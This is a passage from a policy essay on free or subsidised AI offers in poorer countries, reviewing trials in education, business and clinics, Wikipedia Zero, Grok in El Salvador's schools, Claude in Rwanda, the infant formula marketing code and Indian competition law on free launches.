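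The students' scores on a test that covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI rose by 0.31 SD. Their English scores, the main outcome, rose by 0.23 SD. They also did better on their regular end-of-year exams, which suggests they had learned more than how to use the chatbot. Girls gained more than boys, and stronger students gained more than weaker ones.

The comparison students didn't get another after-school program, so the trial measured the effect of the whole program, including about 18 hours of extra English with a teacher in the room. The extra hours might have raised scores without AI. To find out what the chatbot added, researchers would have to compare the program with the same number of hours of textbook work or ordinary teaching. This matters less to a school deciding whether to adopt the whole program, as long as it can supply the teachers too.

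Sierra Leone's result has the same practical implication. In Peru, the laptops came without clear lessons, and teachers barely changed what they did in class. In both AI trials, adults decided when pupils would use AI and what for. The companies' mass offers are closer to Peru's laptop program, because an Indian student who gets ChatGPT Go usually has to work out alone how to learn with it.

A trial in Turkey, a richer country, shows why that can be a problem. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly a thousand high school students, some of whom practiced math with an ordinary version of GPT-4. They solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower than them on an exam taken without it. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers.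 They did even better in practice, and no worse on the exam than students without AI. A free general-purpose chatbot can therefore improve students' homework while harming their learning, depending on how they use it.

### A business adviser in Kenya

Adults may use AI mainly to get something done, in which case it matters less whether they could later do it alone. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a trial of this kind of use with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp for five months, and the others got a standard business guide.

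On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profits. But among owners whose businesses had been doing well, those with the AI did just over 15% better than those without it, while among owners of weaker businesses, those with the AI did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice about equally often, but the weaker ones tended to ask about harder problems, and plausible-sounding advice may harm an owner who has little room for mistakes.

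The models have improved a lot since then, so the losses might be smaller today. Still, in Kenya, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, people who were already ahead gained more. If this pattern holds more widely, a free offer can raise average income or test scores while widening the gap between recipients. A company would miss this if it reported only the average, or only stories from its most enthusiastic users.

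OpenAI reports that tasks that would take a person at least four hours make up nearly 7% of requests from the researchers who use its tools most, against 3.5% for others in the same field. This doesn't show that using AI leads researchers to take on longer tasks, because ambitious researchers may simply use AI more. OpenAI could learn what free access does by holding a lottery among eligible applicants for the next places in its program.

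### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

The largest test in health care took place at Penda Health, a chain of low-cost private clinics in Nairobi. Penda and OpenAI built a tool called AI Consult, which checked clinicians' notes and decisions during visits. It showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a possible mistake was. Clinicians could ignore the signal.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions. For example, a 16% reduction would lower the number of visits with diagnostic errors from 25 in every 100 to 21.

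All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved the care they gave, but patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. A real benefit could be hard to detect, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. But fewer errors in the records don't always mean healthier patients. Clinicians with the tool may also write fuller notes, which makes their care look better to a reviewer.

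OpenAI and Penda both wanted the tool to succeed, which is another reason to seek independent evidence. Penda also worked with PATH, the health organization that had studied drones in Malawi, on a randomized trial of patients' outcomes. The trial is a better test of whether the tool helps patients than the earlier count of errors.

The Penda study also showed that a useful launch can take a lot of work. Clinicians often left red warnings unresolved until Penda's staff trained them, encouraged them to use the tool and tracked how they responded. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million program to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics, beginning in Rwanda. If those clinics get the software without the same support, they may not get the same results as the clinics in Nairobi.

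### The argument over AI for everyone

In a 2026 essay, "The Future Is for Everyone", Mark Zuckerberg argued that individuals should have personal AI systems far more capable than people, and that such systems should not be left to a few governments and technology companies. He said this would help people pursue their own goals, encourage innovation and counterbalance powerful institutions.

The case is strongest where people must now depend on someone more powerful. A tenant could ask an AI to explain a lease before signing it, and a farmer could check a lender's terms without paying a lawyer. Waiting to understand every risk would leave this help to people who can already pay for it. A company that wants to help such people also has good reason to offer its product free, since even 399 rupees a month is a lot for a poor family.

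Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt compared this promise with Zuckerberg's defense of free Facebook access in 2015. In a reply for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, they argued that Facebook had benefited most, by using the program to expand into new markets. They cited Facebook's part in spreading hate speech in Myanmar and election disinformation in the Philippines to argue that a company can expand faster than it can moderate what people do with its product. They did not claim that subsidized access had caused these harms.

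This caution fits the evidence on Myanmar better than the stronger accusation against Free Basics does. It is harder to show that Facebook was the main beneficiary, because researchers have measured only a few of the effects on users. People can ask an AI chatbot about almost anything, while Free Basics let them open only approved websites. But a chatbot usually gives one answer instead of a page of links, so users depend more on the supplier's judgment.

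Trajano and Luyt also questioned whether wide distribution would spread power. Getting AI through Meta may make people more capable and Meta more powerful too. Whether this happens depends on the form of access. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can run it on their own computers and keep using it even if the company changes its terms. Users of an online service have no such protection. But running a large model takes expensive chips and reliable electricity, which much of Southeast Asia lacks, as noted in the Lowy Institute reply. Singapore's SEA-LION models, which were built around the region's languages, show that the region doesn't have to wait for an American company to adapt its product.

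India's telecom rule doesn't prevent the current free offers. Jio and Airtel gave away AI subscriptions but charged customers the same price for data whichever website they visited, so the offers avoid the unfairness that led to the ban on Free Basics. They may still favor one AI supplier over another, as Airtel's exclusive deal with Perplexity did.

### China's and South Korea's versions

Governments have also promised wide access to AI. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI and said China wanted to share its experience and products with other countries, especially in the Global South. Chinese companies had already released the weights of many of their best models. Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese company DeepSeek's models two to four times as much as people in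 other regions.

Free weights reduce dependence on the supplier, because nobody can start charging for a copy that a university has already downloaded. China may still gain influence if engineers learn its models first, or if countries buy Chinese chips and data centers to run them. People in Africa may choose DeepSeek's models simply for their price and quality, so the models' popularity there is not evidence of how well giving them away builds influence.

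During his 2025 presidential campaign, Lee Jae-myung promised all South Koreans free access to a Korean AI system. That August, his government chose five teams of companies and researchers to develop models and gave them computing power. The plan was partly industrial policy, since the government wanted an alternative to foreign suppliers. Voters can hold a government responsible for such a scheme more easily than Indian users can hold OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT Go, but they may have less protection if the government wants to monitor what they ask.

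### Defenders first

Safety can justify a very different launch order. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software through a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

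The reasoning was that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, so if everyone had got the model on the same day, attackers could have exploited flaws before anyone could fix them. Delaying wider release disadvantages organizations that Anthropic didn't select. A bank in Nairobi benefits when a large company repairs software that both of them use, but nobody else will repair software that the bank wrote itself.

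Restricting a model also makes it look powerful, which is good publicity, so an outside check on the danger is useful. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws. The review supports Anthropic's caution but doesn't prove that two months was the right delay or that Anthropic chose the right organizations.

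The Indian offers had no similar safety purpose. Google gave Jio's customers the Gemini plan it was already selling elsewhere, so they were not testing a new model on behalf of richer users. ChatGPT Go started in India, but it was a cheaper package of existing technology. Jaspreet Bindra, an AI consultant, warned in Inc42 that cheap models could increase fraud and misinformation where many people have little experience with digital services. Sheth replied that people who understand AI are less likely to fall for its fakes. Neither had data from the free offers to support his view.

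### Has free AI changed public opinion?

There is no good evidence that any of these launches made the public more willing to accept AI. The number of users in India is weak evidence of acceptance, because people can use AI without accepting it.

The United States offers a longer but rough comparison. ChatGPT has been free there since November 30, 2022. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who had ever used it rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025. But the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Free access and rising use don't guarantee that people will worry less. Concern might have risen even more without them, since the news about AI also changed.

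Attitudes toward AI also differed greatly between countries before the recent offers began. In spring 2025, Pew found that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with half of Americans. A company that launches in a country where people already welcome AI could take credit for an attitude it didn't create.

Google's African offer would allow a better test. Researchers could survey people in the 27 countries and in similar countries outside the program, then compare the results using difference-in-differences. They would need to survey students separately, because few other people received the offer and a change among students would hardly show in a national average. They should also ask whether people want regulators to let companies use AI in schools, hospitals and government, since a student may like a free chatbot and still object to an AI system that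 grades exams.

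## How can an outsider judge a charitable AI launch?

A journalist, official or researcher can start with seven questions and look for the answers in contracts, privacy terms and lobbying records, without waiting for AI companies to publish what happened when their free offers ended.

| Question | Answer that suggests benefit | Answer that suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Is the offer exclusive? | Rivals can join on the same terms | The recipient has to turn rivals away |
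| What happens when it ends? | It stops, or continues at a price agreed at the start | It becomes a paid service at a price the supplier chooses later |
| Who holds the data? | The user or school controls them and can have them deleted | The supplier keeps them and can use them for other products |
| Can users leave with their work? | They can export it in a format that other products open | Only the supplier's product can read it |
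| Who evaluates it, and against what? | Outsiders compare it with another use of the same money | The supplier counts sign-ups and collects testimonials |
| Are the safeguards the same as at home? | Users get the same age checks, privacy and ways to complain | The supplier leaves out protections that it provides at home |
| Does the supplier cite it in lobbying elsewhere? | It cites independent results, including disappointing ones | It cites the number of people helped when it asks for looser rules |

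The questions about exclusivity, expiry, data and leaving mainly concern market capture, the evaluation question concerns benefit, and the lobbying question concerns public acceptance. Counting good and bad answers would hide these differences, because a launch with excellent terms may still do nothing for its recipients.

### How the answers can mislead

If a ministry trains all its teachers on one product, that can keep rivals out even when the contract has no exclusivity clause. Airtel's customers still had a choice under an exclusive deal, because they could take free Perplexity from Airtel and free ChatGPT Go from OpenAI. An outsider can ask how much money and retraining the ministry would need to add a second supplier.

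Simply ending an offer may still harm people by taking away something they have come to rely on. The offer may also leave nothing behind, as when Matternet tested drones in Malawi and then turned to richer countries. The safest arrangement is to state the later price, and who will pay it, before anyone starts using the product.

A supplier that promises not to sell data can still use it. Facebook, for example, could record how people used other companies' sites on Free Basics. Local control isn't always safer, since a government that holds pupils' chats can read them.

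A reporter can check in an afternoon whether users can take their work elsewhere by creating a file, exporting it and opening it in a rival product. But being able to export work doesn't mean that users' skills will carry over too. Peruvian children who had learned to use the XO laptop were not clearly better than other children at using ordinary PCs.

Even sincere praise from teachers and officials is weak evidence. Most Uruguayan principals thought the laptops had helped pupils learn, but test scores did not confirm it.

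A supplier may offer the same safeguards everywhere because they are weak everywhere. A review by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for children, found that the chatbot Grok didn't effectively identify which users were children or teenagers (reported in Education Week, 2026). A poor country that got the American safeguards would get this fault too. The comparison between countries should also cover how the supplier prepared for each launch. Matternet, for example, spent only a week adapting its drones before it flew them over Malawi's capital.

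Finally, a foreign launch that a company mentions to a regulator may be relevant evidence, though the regulator may ignore it. Zipline publicized its African deliveries when it won its American approval, but the FAA's findings did not mention them.

### Wikipedia Zero

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, started Wikipedia Zero in 2012 and published its terms. The foundation's *Wikipedia Zero and Net Neutrality* (2014) explained that it neither paid mobile operators nor took money from them, and that it gave none of them exclusive rights. Operators also couldn't sell free access to Wikipedia as part of a limited bundle of services. These terms ruled out some of the practices critics feared from Facebook, although Wikipedia still had an advantage over websites that cost money to visit.

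The program's reach is easy to overstate. Inverse reported that 97 companies had provided free access to more than 800 million people in 72 countries. The Next Web's *Wikipedia’s no-cost version for people without mobile data plans is dead* (2018) describes the 800 million as a cumulative number of subscribers, so a customer of a participating operator could count toward the total without ever opening Wikipedia. The number of readers may have been far smaller, since the foundation gave low awareness as a reason for ending the program.

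Inverse also reports that people in Angola used the free access to Wikipedia to share copyrighted files. A free service that allows uploads can become free file storage for people who can't afford data. Inverse also mentions the objection that the foundation had too much power over information in places where Wikipedia was one of the few sites people could open. Publishing fair contract terms doesn't remove that influence.

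In February 2018, the foundation announced that it would sign no new partners and would let the existing agreements expire that year. Engadget's *Wikipedia ends no-cost mobile access for developing countries* (2018) reports that participation had dropped sharply since 2016 and that mobile data had become cheaper. Operators could continue the free access on their own, as ITWeb pointed out for South Africa. The program did not become a paid service, and readers who bought data could still use Wikipedia. Readers who still couldn't afford data may have lost access, but the subscriber count doesn't measure how many did.

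### Grok in El Salvador's schools

On December 11, 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador announced an agreement to bring xAI's chatbot, Grok, to the country's public schools. xAI (2025) promised lessons adapted to each pupil, for over a million pupils in more than 5,000 schools, within two years. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) noted that the company had not explained the technical details.

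The announcement also gives no price and no terms on exclusivity, data ownership, independent evaluation or what happens after two years. The contract may cover all of these, and its terms may be good, but pupils, parents and rival suppliers can't check that from the announcement.

| Question | Wikipedia Zero | Grok in El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | No, under its published principles | No terms in the announcement, but other companies also supply the schools |
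| After it ends? | Agreements expired, and operators could continue on their own | No price or plan in the announcement |
| Data? | Readers needed no account and saw no advertising | xAI and the government plan to create datasets, with no owner named |
| Leaving with work? | Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text | No terms in the announcement |
| Evaluation? | A count of subscribers, not of readers or what they learned | An international test in pilot schools, without a randomized comparison |
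| Same safeguards? | The same encyclopedia as in rich countries | A promise to develop rules for audits and safety |
| Use elsewhere? | Supporters cited it in the debate over zero-rating | xAI invited other governments to get in touch |

El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) reports that two companies besides xAI, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, are developing tools for the program. The government also signed an agreement with Google in 2023 to help modernize public services, according to Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026). xAI therefore doesn't seem to be El Salvador's only technology supplier, though one company's product could still become hard to replace in the classroom.

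The partners clearly want the launch to influence other countries. In xAI's announcement, Bukele called El Salvador a "testbed for innovation". According to Dinero, a Salvadoran business publication, the partners will also write regulatory guidelines as a reference for other countries. Those guidelines could be useful, but a supplier that helps write them has a reason to prefer rules its product already meets. Neither Bukele's remark nor the plan to write guidelines is evidence that xAI has used the project in lobbying.

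The public knows more about a similar xAI offer in the United States. The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced that xAI was offering Grok to agencies at the lowest price and for the longest term of any deal in its program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. xAI can evidently work with a government that discloses such terms. It isn't clear whether xAI or the Salvadoran government chose to disclose less in El Salvador.

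A reporter there has several ways to find out more. The Government of El Salvador (2025) listed transparency and accountability among the aims of its AI law, alongside protections for companies, so the reporter has some grounds for requesting the contract. The World Bank is also lending money for the wider school reform. Early Warning System, a service that tracks development bank projects, has a page called *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, which lists the loan agreement and the bank's assessment of social risks and explains how to request more information or file a complaint.

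### Claude in Rwanda

Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic is smaller and somewhat clearer. It grew out of an education project that Anthropic (2025) announced with the government and ALX, an African company that trains people for tech jobs. Up to 2,000 educators and some civil servants would learn to use AI, including Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Those who finished would get a year of access, according to the Ministry of Education's *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*.

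In February 2026, Rwanda's government and Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum that added health care and access for government programmers. Anthropic emphasized training and "local autonomy", while the Ministry of ICT and Innovation emphasized "strong country ownership" in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. Neither account explains who will hold the data, whether Rwanda can bring in another supplier, or what a teacher will pay after the free year.

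These details matter most for the government's own software. A teacher who loses Claude can probably plan lessons with another chatbot, but a ministry that has built a service on Claude may have to rewrite and retest it before changing suppliers. Rwanda could reduce this risk by asking ministry programmers to try each new service with a second company's model before patients or taxpayers start using it.

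### What a good evaluation needs

El Salvador's school results show why an impressive test score isn't enough to judge a launch. In September 2026, Bukele announced that pupils in 171 public schools with AI tutors had scored about the same as the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. They had taken PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test for individual schools. The World Bank cautioned that the results did not represent the whole country (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*).

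The schools already had advantages. Bukele said they joined because they had basic infrastructure, internet connections and communities willing to take part (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). Only 1,198 pupils took the test, about seven per school, and Bitcoin News describes them as volunteers. If keen pupils were more likely to volunteer, their scores would overstate how well even these schools were doing.

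The size of the gap is another reason for doubt, because a difference this large probably depends a lot on which schools and pupils took part. El Salvador's national reading average in 2025 was 366 points, while Germany's in 2022 was 480. PISA's designers set the scale so that one standard deviation across rich countries was 100 points, so the pilot pupils were more than one standard deviation above the national average. That is about four times the gain from the AI tutor in Sierra Leone, though that trial lasted only eight weeks.

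The results are even weaker evidence about Grok. The program began with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), and xAI joined only six months before the test in June 2026. The schools also got teacher training, equipment and other support. Bukele acknowledged that the results couldn't be credited to AI tutors alone, and El Salvador in English (2026) reported that isolating the tutors' effect would require a different experimental design.

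National test scores can't show whether the launch helped pupils either. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) reports gains since 2022 of 12 points in science, 3 in math and 2 in reading. But pupils took the PISA test in 2025, before the agreement with xAI, and most of the country's schools were not in the pilot.

The program had reached more than 1,000 schools by September 2026, and Bukele planned to cover every public school within 18 months. At little extra cost, the ministry could improve the evaluation by using a lottery to decide which of the remaining schools with adequate internet connections go first, then comparing them with those still waiting. No school would lose its place, but the comparison would last only until the final schools joined.

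The choice of comparison also matters, because a ministry needs to know whether the program is better than something else it could buy. *Remote Tutoring with Low-tech Means to Accelerate Learning* (2022) evaluated one alternative, remote math lessons for children aged 9 to 14, in an experiment covering three of El Salvador's departments. The government could give some schools AI tutors and others remote human tutors at the same cost per pupil.

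That cost should include more than the software. The wider reform will cost about $1.065 billion, according to Early Warning System. If it reaches its target of 500,000 pupils, as reported by Estrategia & Negocios, that is roughly $2,100 per pupil, even if xAI charges nothing. Much of the money will pay for training, materials and connections that would be useful without Grok, so evaluators also need a comparison group of schools that gets all of these but no AI tutor.

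Evaluators should choose their main outcomes before they see the results. If a program has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A supplier could then publish only that one. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2025) sets out in advance the analysis for a randomized trial of an AI lesson-planning tool for math teachers in low-income public schools in Bogotá, Colombia. Readers can compare this plan with the preliminary results that Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026) released six months later.

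Measurement should continue after the free period, when the effects on learning and the market become easier to separate. Pupils should take at least one test without AI, because the Turkish students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did worse when they had to work without it. Researchers should count who paid and who left, and also ask those who stayed whether they tried to leave, since some may have stayed only because they couldn't move their work elsewhere.

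Using an independent test doesn't make the whole evaluation independent. The OECD, which runs PISA, has no stake in Grok, but its test can't correct for how schools and pupils came to take part. A supplier can pay for a good evaluation if outside researchers choose the sample, hold the raw data and can publish without the supplier's permission. In Rwanda, a working group from ALX, Anthropic and the government will document the project's findings to inform national policy and future products, according to Tech Labari's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*. The group may learn a lot about how teachers use Claude, but all its members have reasons to want the project to continue.

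Lenders can create similar pressure. The World Bank (2026) approved a $501 million loan for El Salvador's reform and will pay it out as the country makes progress on learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions. This rewards the ministry for helping children learn, but may also encourage it to keep using a product that doesn't help. The people who measure progress should therefore not depend on the ministry for their next contract.

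### Could scrutiny do more harm than good?

Questions, trials and bad publicity may discourage useful gifts. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, defended Wikipedia Zero in *What the 'zero rating' debate reveals about net neutrality*, partly by arguing that data limits kept people in poor countries from reading and contributing to Wikipedia. If critics had stopped the program, some readers would have got nothing in its place.

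Whether scrutiny helps recipients depends on which launches it stops. Suppose it deters two useful launches worth $1 million each to recipients and two harmful ones that would each have cost them $2 million. Recipients end up $2 million better off. If the harmful launches would have cost only $500,000 each, recipients end up $1 million worse off. There are no good estimates of these amounts for AI, so critics shouldn't assume that more scrutiny is always better.

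Most of the seven questions cost little to answer, however. Wikimedia published its principles and still worked with 97 operators, although some others may have refused because of them. A trial is much more expensive and makes little sense for a gift of 50 subscriptions to one college. It is easier to justify before a government puts a product in 5,000 schools, where even a small harm would affect many children. Very detailed demands could also favor large companies over small nonprofits, because large companies can afford staff to fill in the forms.

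Another objection is that companies can do good for selfish reasons. They can, and Microsoft's $3 software for schoolchildren may have been a bargain even though the company hoped to profit from it. But none of the seven questions requires an outsider to guess a supplier's motives.

A company's motives matter when its contract leaves something undecided. El Salvador doesn't need to know whether xAI cares more about children or revenue if their agreement fixes the price for the third year. But if xAI can set that price, the ministry has to guess how the company will behave once a million pupils are using its product.

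## Which rules could keep the benefits and limit market capture?

A law can set the same terms for every supplier in advance, whereas a ministry that signs a vague contract has to trust its supplier. Governments have regulated free offers of infant formula for longer than those of any other product. Free samples could leave mothers physically dependent on formula.

### Infant formula and the 1981 code

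In the 1960s, infant formula sales were falling in rich countries because birth rates were lower and support for breastfeeding was growing, so manufacturers looked for customers in poorer countries. *Mortality from Nestlé's Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues, 2018) describes how critics accused Nestlé, the largest manufacturer, of giving hospitals free or cheap formula, which "milk nurses", saleswomen in nurses' uniforms, often handed to new mothers. A mother who feeds her newborn formula may stop producing enough milk, so a few days of free formula in the hospital could leave her buying it for months. In its annual report for 1969, Nestlé told investors that mothers were easier to reach in maternity hospitals, where the medical staff influenced what they fed their babies.

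Many of these families had only dirty water to mix with the powder. A 1974 pamphlet, *The Baby Killer*, drew wide attention to the problem, and campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé in 1977. After US Senate hearings in 1978, the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF brought governments, companies and activists together. This led to the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes, which WHO's member states adopted in 1981. Under the code, formula stays on sale, but companies should not give samples to mothers, promote formula in health facilities or offer health workers gifts to recommend it. Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984.

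Campaigners and officials claimed that formula killed a million or more babies a year, but they did not get these figures by comparing places with and without it. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues made such a comparison, using surveys in which mothers in 38 countries reported 2.6 million births and any deaths. They took the year Nestlé entered each market from the company's annual reports, then compared babies born to the same mother before and after Nestlé arrived in 18 countries. They used the other 20 countries to account for changes that would have happened anyway.

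In households with unclean water, deaths in the first year of life rose by 19.4 per 1,000 births, or 27%, in the five years after Nestlé's arrival. In households with clean water, the estimated rise was 3.6 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The harm seems to have come mainly from contaminated water rather than from the loss of breast milk. It was also concentrated among infants whose mothers had little schooling and may have had trouble following the formula instructions.

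In 1981, about 11 million babies were born to households with unclean water in countries where Nestlé sold formula. At 19.4 extra deaths per 1,000 births, about 212,000 babies died as a result that year, with a 95% confidence interval of 114,000 to 310,000. The uncertainty is wider than this range, which covers only chance variation in the estimated effect. The calculation also assumes that the effect estimated for Nestlé's first five years in a country held in countries it had entered long before. The surveys recorded a family's water source only at the time of the interview, which may have made the estimate too low. Other manufacturers often arrived at about the same time, so their products may have caused some of the deaths.

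The estimate also changed a lot between versions of the paper. An earlier abstract, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, covered 46 countries and put the increase at 9.4 deaths per 1,000 births, about half the later figure. Both versions found substantial harm where water was unsafe. But they measured the arrival of formula rather than free samples, so they can't show how many deaths a ban on samples would have prevented.

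### What the code changed

Nestlé's 1984 promise did not end the harm. In countries Nestlé entered after 1984, Anttila-Hughes and colleagues estimate 12.4 extra deaths per 1,000 births among families with unclean water. That is lower than the main estimate, but these countries may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways. Activists resumed the boycott in 1988, after evidence that Nestlé was still supplying clinics with free and cheap formula. In 2019, Nestlé's own compliance report listed 107 violations.

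The code binds companies only where a government turns it into law, and many governments have done so only in part. By 2020, 136 of 194 countries had some legal measure, but only 51 banned free or low-cost supplies in the health system, according to The News' *Countries failing to stop harmful marketing of formula milk*. By March 2024, 146 countries had some measure (Dairy Business MEA, *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations*, 2024). Yet in May 2026, NCD Alliance complained in its *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026) that only 33 countries had laws substantially in line with the code.

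Formula companies have also kept marketing. A study by WHO, UNICEF and the advertising group M&C Saatchi found that they still gave out samples, joined mothers' groups on messaging apps and paid some health workers commission (Taipei Times, 2022). According to NCD Alliance, 84% of women surveyed in Britain, 92% in Vietnam and 97% in China had seen or heard formula marketing.

Laws may still help. WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026) reports that countries with stronger laws have higher breastfeeding rates. But governments that pass strong laws probably also train midwives and give mothers longer leave, so the laws may not be the cause.

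A government could adapt part of the infant formula marketing code to AI by forbidding suppliers to pay teachers or doctors for recommending their products. Recipients would lose almost nothing. A ban on free AI subscriptions would be harder to justify than a ban on free formula, because most mothers can provide breast milk, which is free and better than formula, while a student who loses a free AI tutor may have no tutor at all.

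### When is a low price illegal?

Competition law also limits free offers through its rules against predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up, then raises its price. Courts identify it by comparing the price with the company's costs, often its average variable cost, which is the extra cost of serving customers divided by the number served. For an AI plan, this includes the cost of the computing power that answers users' questions, but usually not the cost of training the model.

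Suppose a company gives 10 million people a free year of a plan that costs 50 rupees per user per month to run. It spends 600 rupees on each user, or 6 billion rupees in total, so a price of zero is below cost. But if the company earns 60 rupees a month per user from advertising and the court counts that income, the plan covers its variable cost. A free product with no other income always fails the cost test, even if it harms nobody, so the law needs further conditions.

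*Reliance Jio* (Bhatia and Palepu, 2016) explains that India's Competition Act adds two conditions for predatory pricing. The company must aim to reduce competition or eliminate competitors, and it must already be dominant in its market. The European Union's rule on predatory pricing also applies only to dominant companies. It presumes abuse if they charge less than average variable cost, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company could recover its losses.

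In the United States, it does matter whether the company could recover its losses. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that a low price harms competition only if the company is likely to recoup its losses later by charging above the competitive price. In the example, suppose 1 million people subscribe after the free year and the competitive price is 200 rupees a month. To recover 6 billion rupees in two years, the company must charge each subscriber an extra 250 rupees a month, or 450 in total. If a good rival still charges 220, most subscribers will leave and the plan will fail. It can work only if the free year drove out the rivals and something keeps new ones from entering.

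This condition protects many harmless price cuts, but it misses a common kind of market capture that predatory pricing law isn't designed to address. A company can recover the cost of a free year from users who find it hard to leave, as in Farrell and Klemperer's model, even if all its rivals stay in business.

A regulator would also need the company's internal accounts. Jio customers get a free Google plan that retails for 35,100 rupees, but that price is a poor guide to what the plan costs Google to supply.

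### The complaint against Jio

The Competition Commission of India applied these rules to Reliance Jio's free launch of September 2016. Airtel, an established operator, complained that Jio was pricing below its average variable cost. Airtel's best evidence was that operators had to pay 14 paisa (0.14 rupees) a minute when their customers called another network, while Jio charged its own customers nothing. MediaNama's *Here's why CCI dismissed Airtel's complaint against Jio* (2017) reports that Airtel also accused Jio's parent company of funding the losses to create a monopoly.

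The Competition Commission of India dismissed the complaint on June 9, 2017, and used the same reasoning six days later to close a case that two individuals had brought. The later order, *C. Shanmugam & Other vs Reliance Jio Infocomm Limited & Ors* (2017), reproduces the main arguments.

The outcome depended largely on how the commission defined the market. Airtel wanted it to consider only 4G services, where it said Jio had 66% of the country's base stations. The commission chose all wireless telecom services in each of India's 22 telecom regions, because 3G and 4G prices were similar and customers were moving from one to the other. Jio had signed up about 72 million customers in four months, but that was only 6.4% of the national market, compared with Airtel's 23.5%, and Jio had no more than 7% in any region. The commission added that Jio probably wouldn't have been dominant even in a 4G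 market, given the strength of its rivals.

The commission had not found Jio dominant, so there could be no abuse of dominance and it did not have to decide whether Jio's prices were below cost. It still commented that "providing free services cannot by itself raise competition concerns". Concerns would arise only if a dominant company offered them to exclude rivals. The commission also noted that customers could easily change operators, and MediaNama points out that they could keep their phone numbers.

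The telecom regulator, TRAI, had reached a similar conclusion in October 2016, when it found no merit in objections to the free offer, according to an order by Singh, chair of the tribunal that heard the appeals. Bhatia and Palepu report that complaints about deep discounts by Uber, Ola, Flipkart and Amazon had also failed because none of the companies was dominant.

By 2020 Jio was India's largest mobile operator, and most of the smaller private companies on the commission's list had closed, merged or sold their businesses. The commission may still have been right, since Indians got very cheap data, Airtel remained a strong competitor, and some of the companies that left had already been weak. But the case shows a weakness in the dominance rule. A free launch may be how a company becomes dominant, and by the time its share is large enough for the law to apply, the offer may be over, as Jio's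 was before the commission ruled.

### Action on free and bundled AI

In a study of AI published on October 6, 2025, the Competition Commission of India warned of exclusive partnerships and lock-in to one company's products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Commission released market study report on nexus between Artificial Intelligence*. *Competition, October 2025* (2025), a summary by the law firm TT&A, describes the commission's approach as "light touch", with companies regulating themselves. Airtel's exclusive deal with Perplexity was already under way when the study came out, and the free offers from Google and OpenAI followed within weeks.

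The study also suggests that the Indian companies with the most to lose are those building large models that compete directly with OpenAI's and Google's. ProMarket reports that these made up only 3% of the start-ups it covered, while about two-thirds were developing AI applications. Free chatbots may help this larger group by getting customers used to AI, though a start-up whose app does much the same as ChatGPT could lose its business.

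Even if the commission opened a case now, it might be too slow. It ordered an investigation of Google's treatment of gaming apps in November 2024 and closed the case in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *CCI closes antitrust inquiry against Google over real-money gaming apps* (2026). Those 22 months are longer than the 12- and 18-month free periods that AI companies offered in India.

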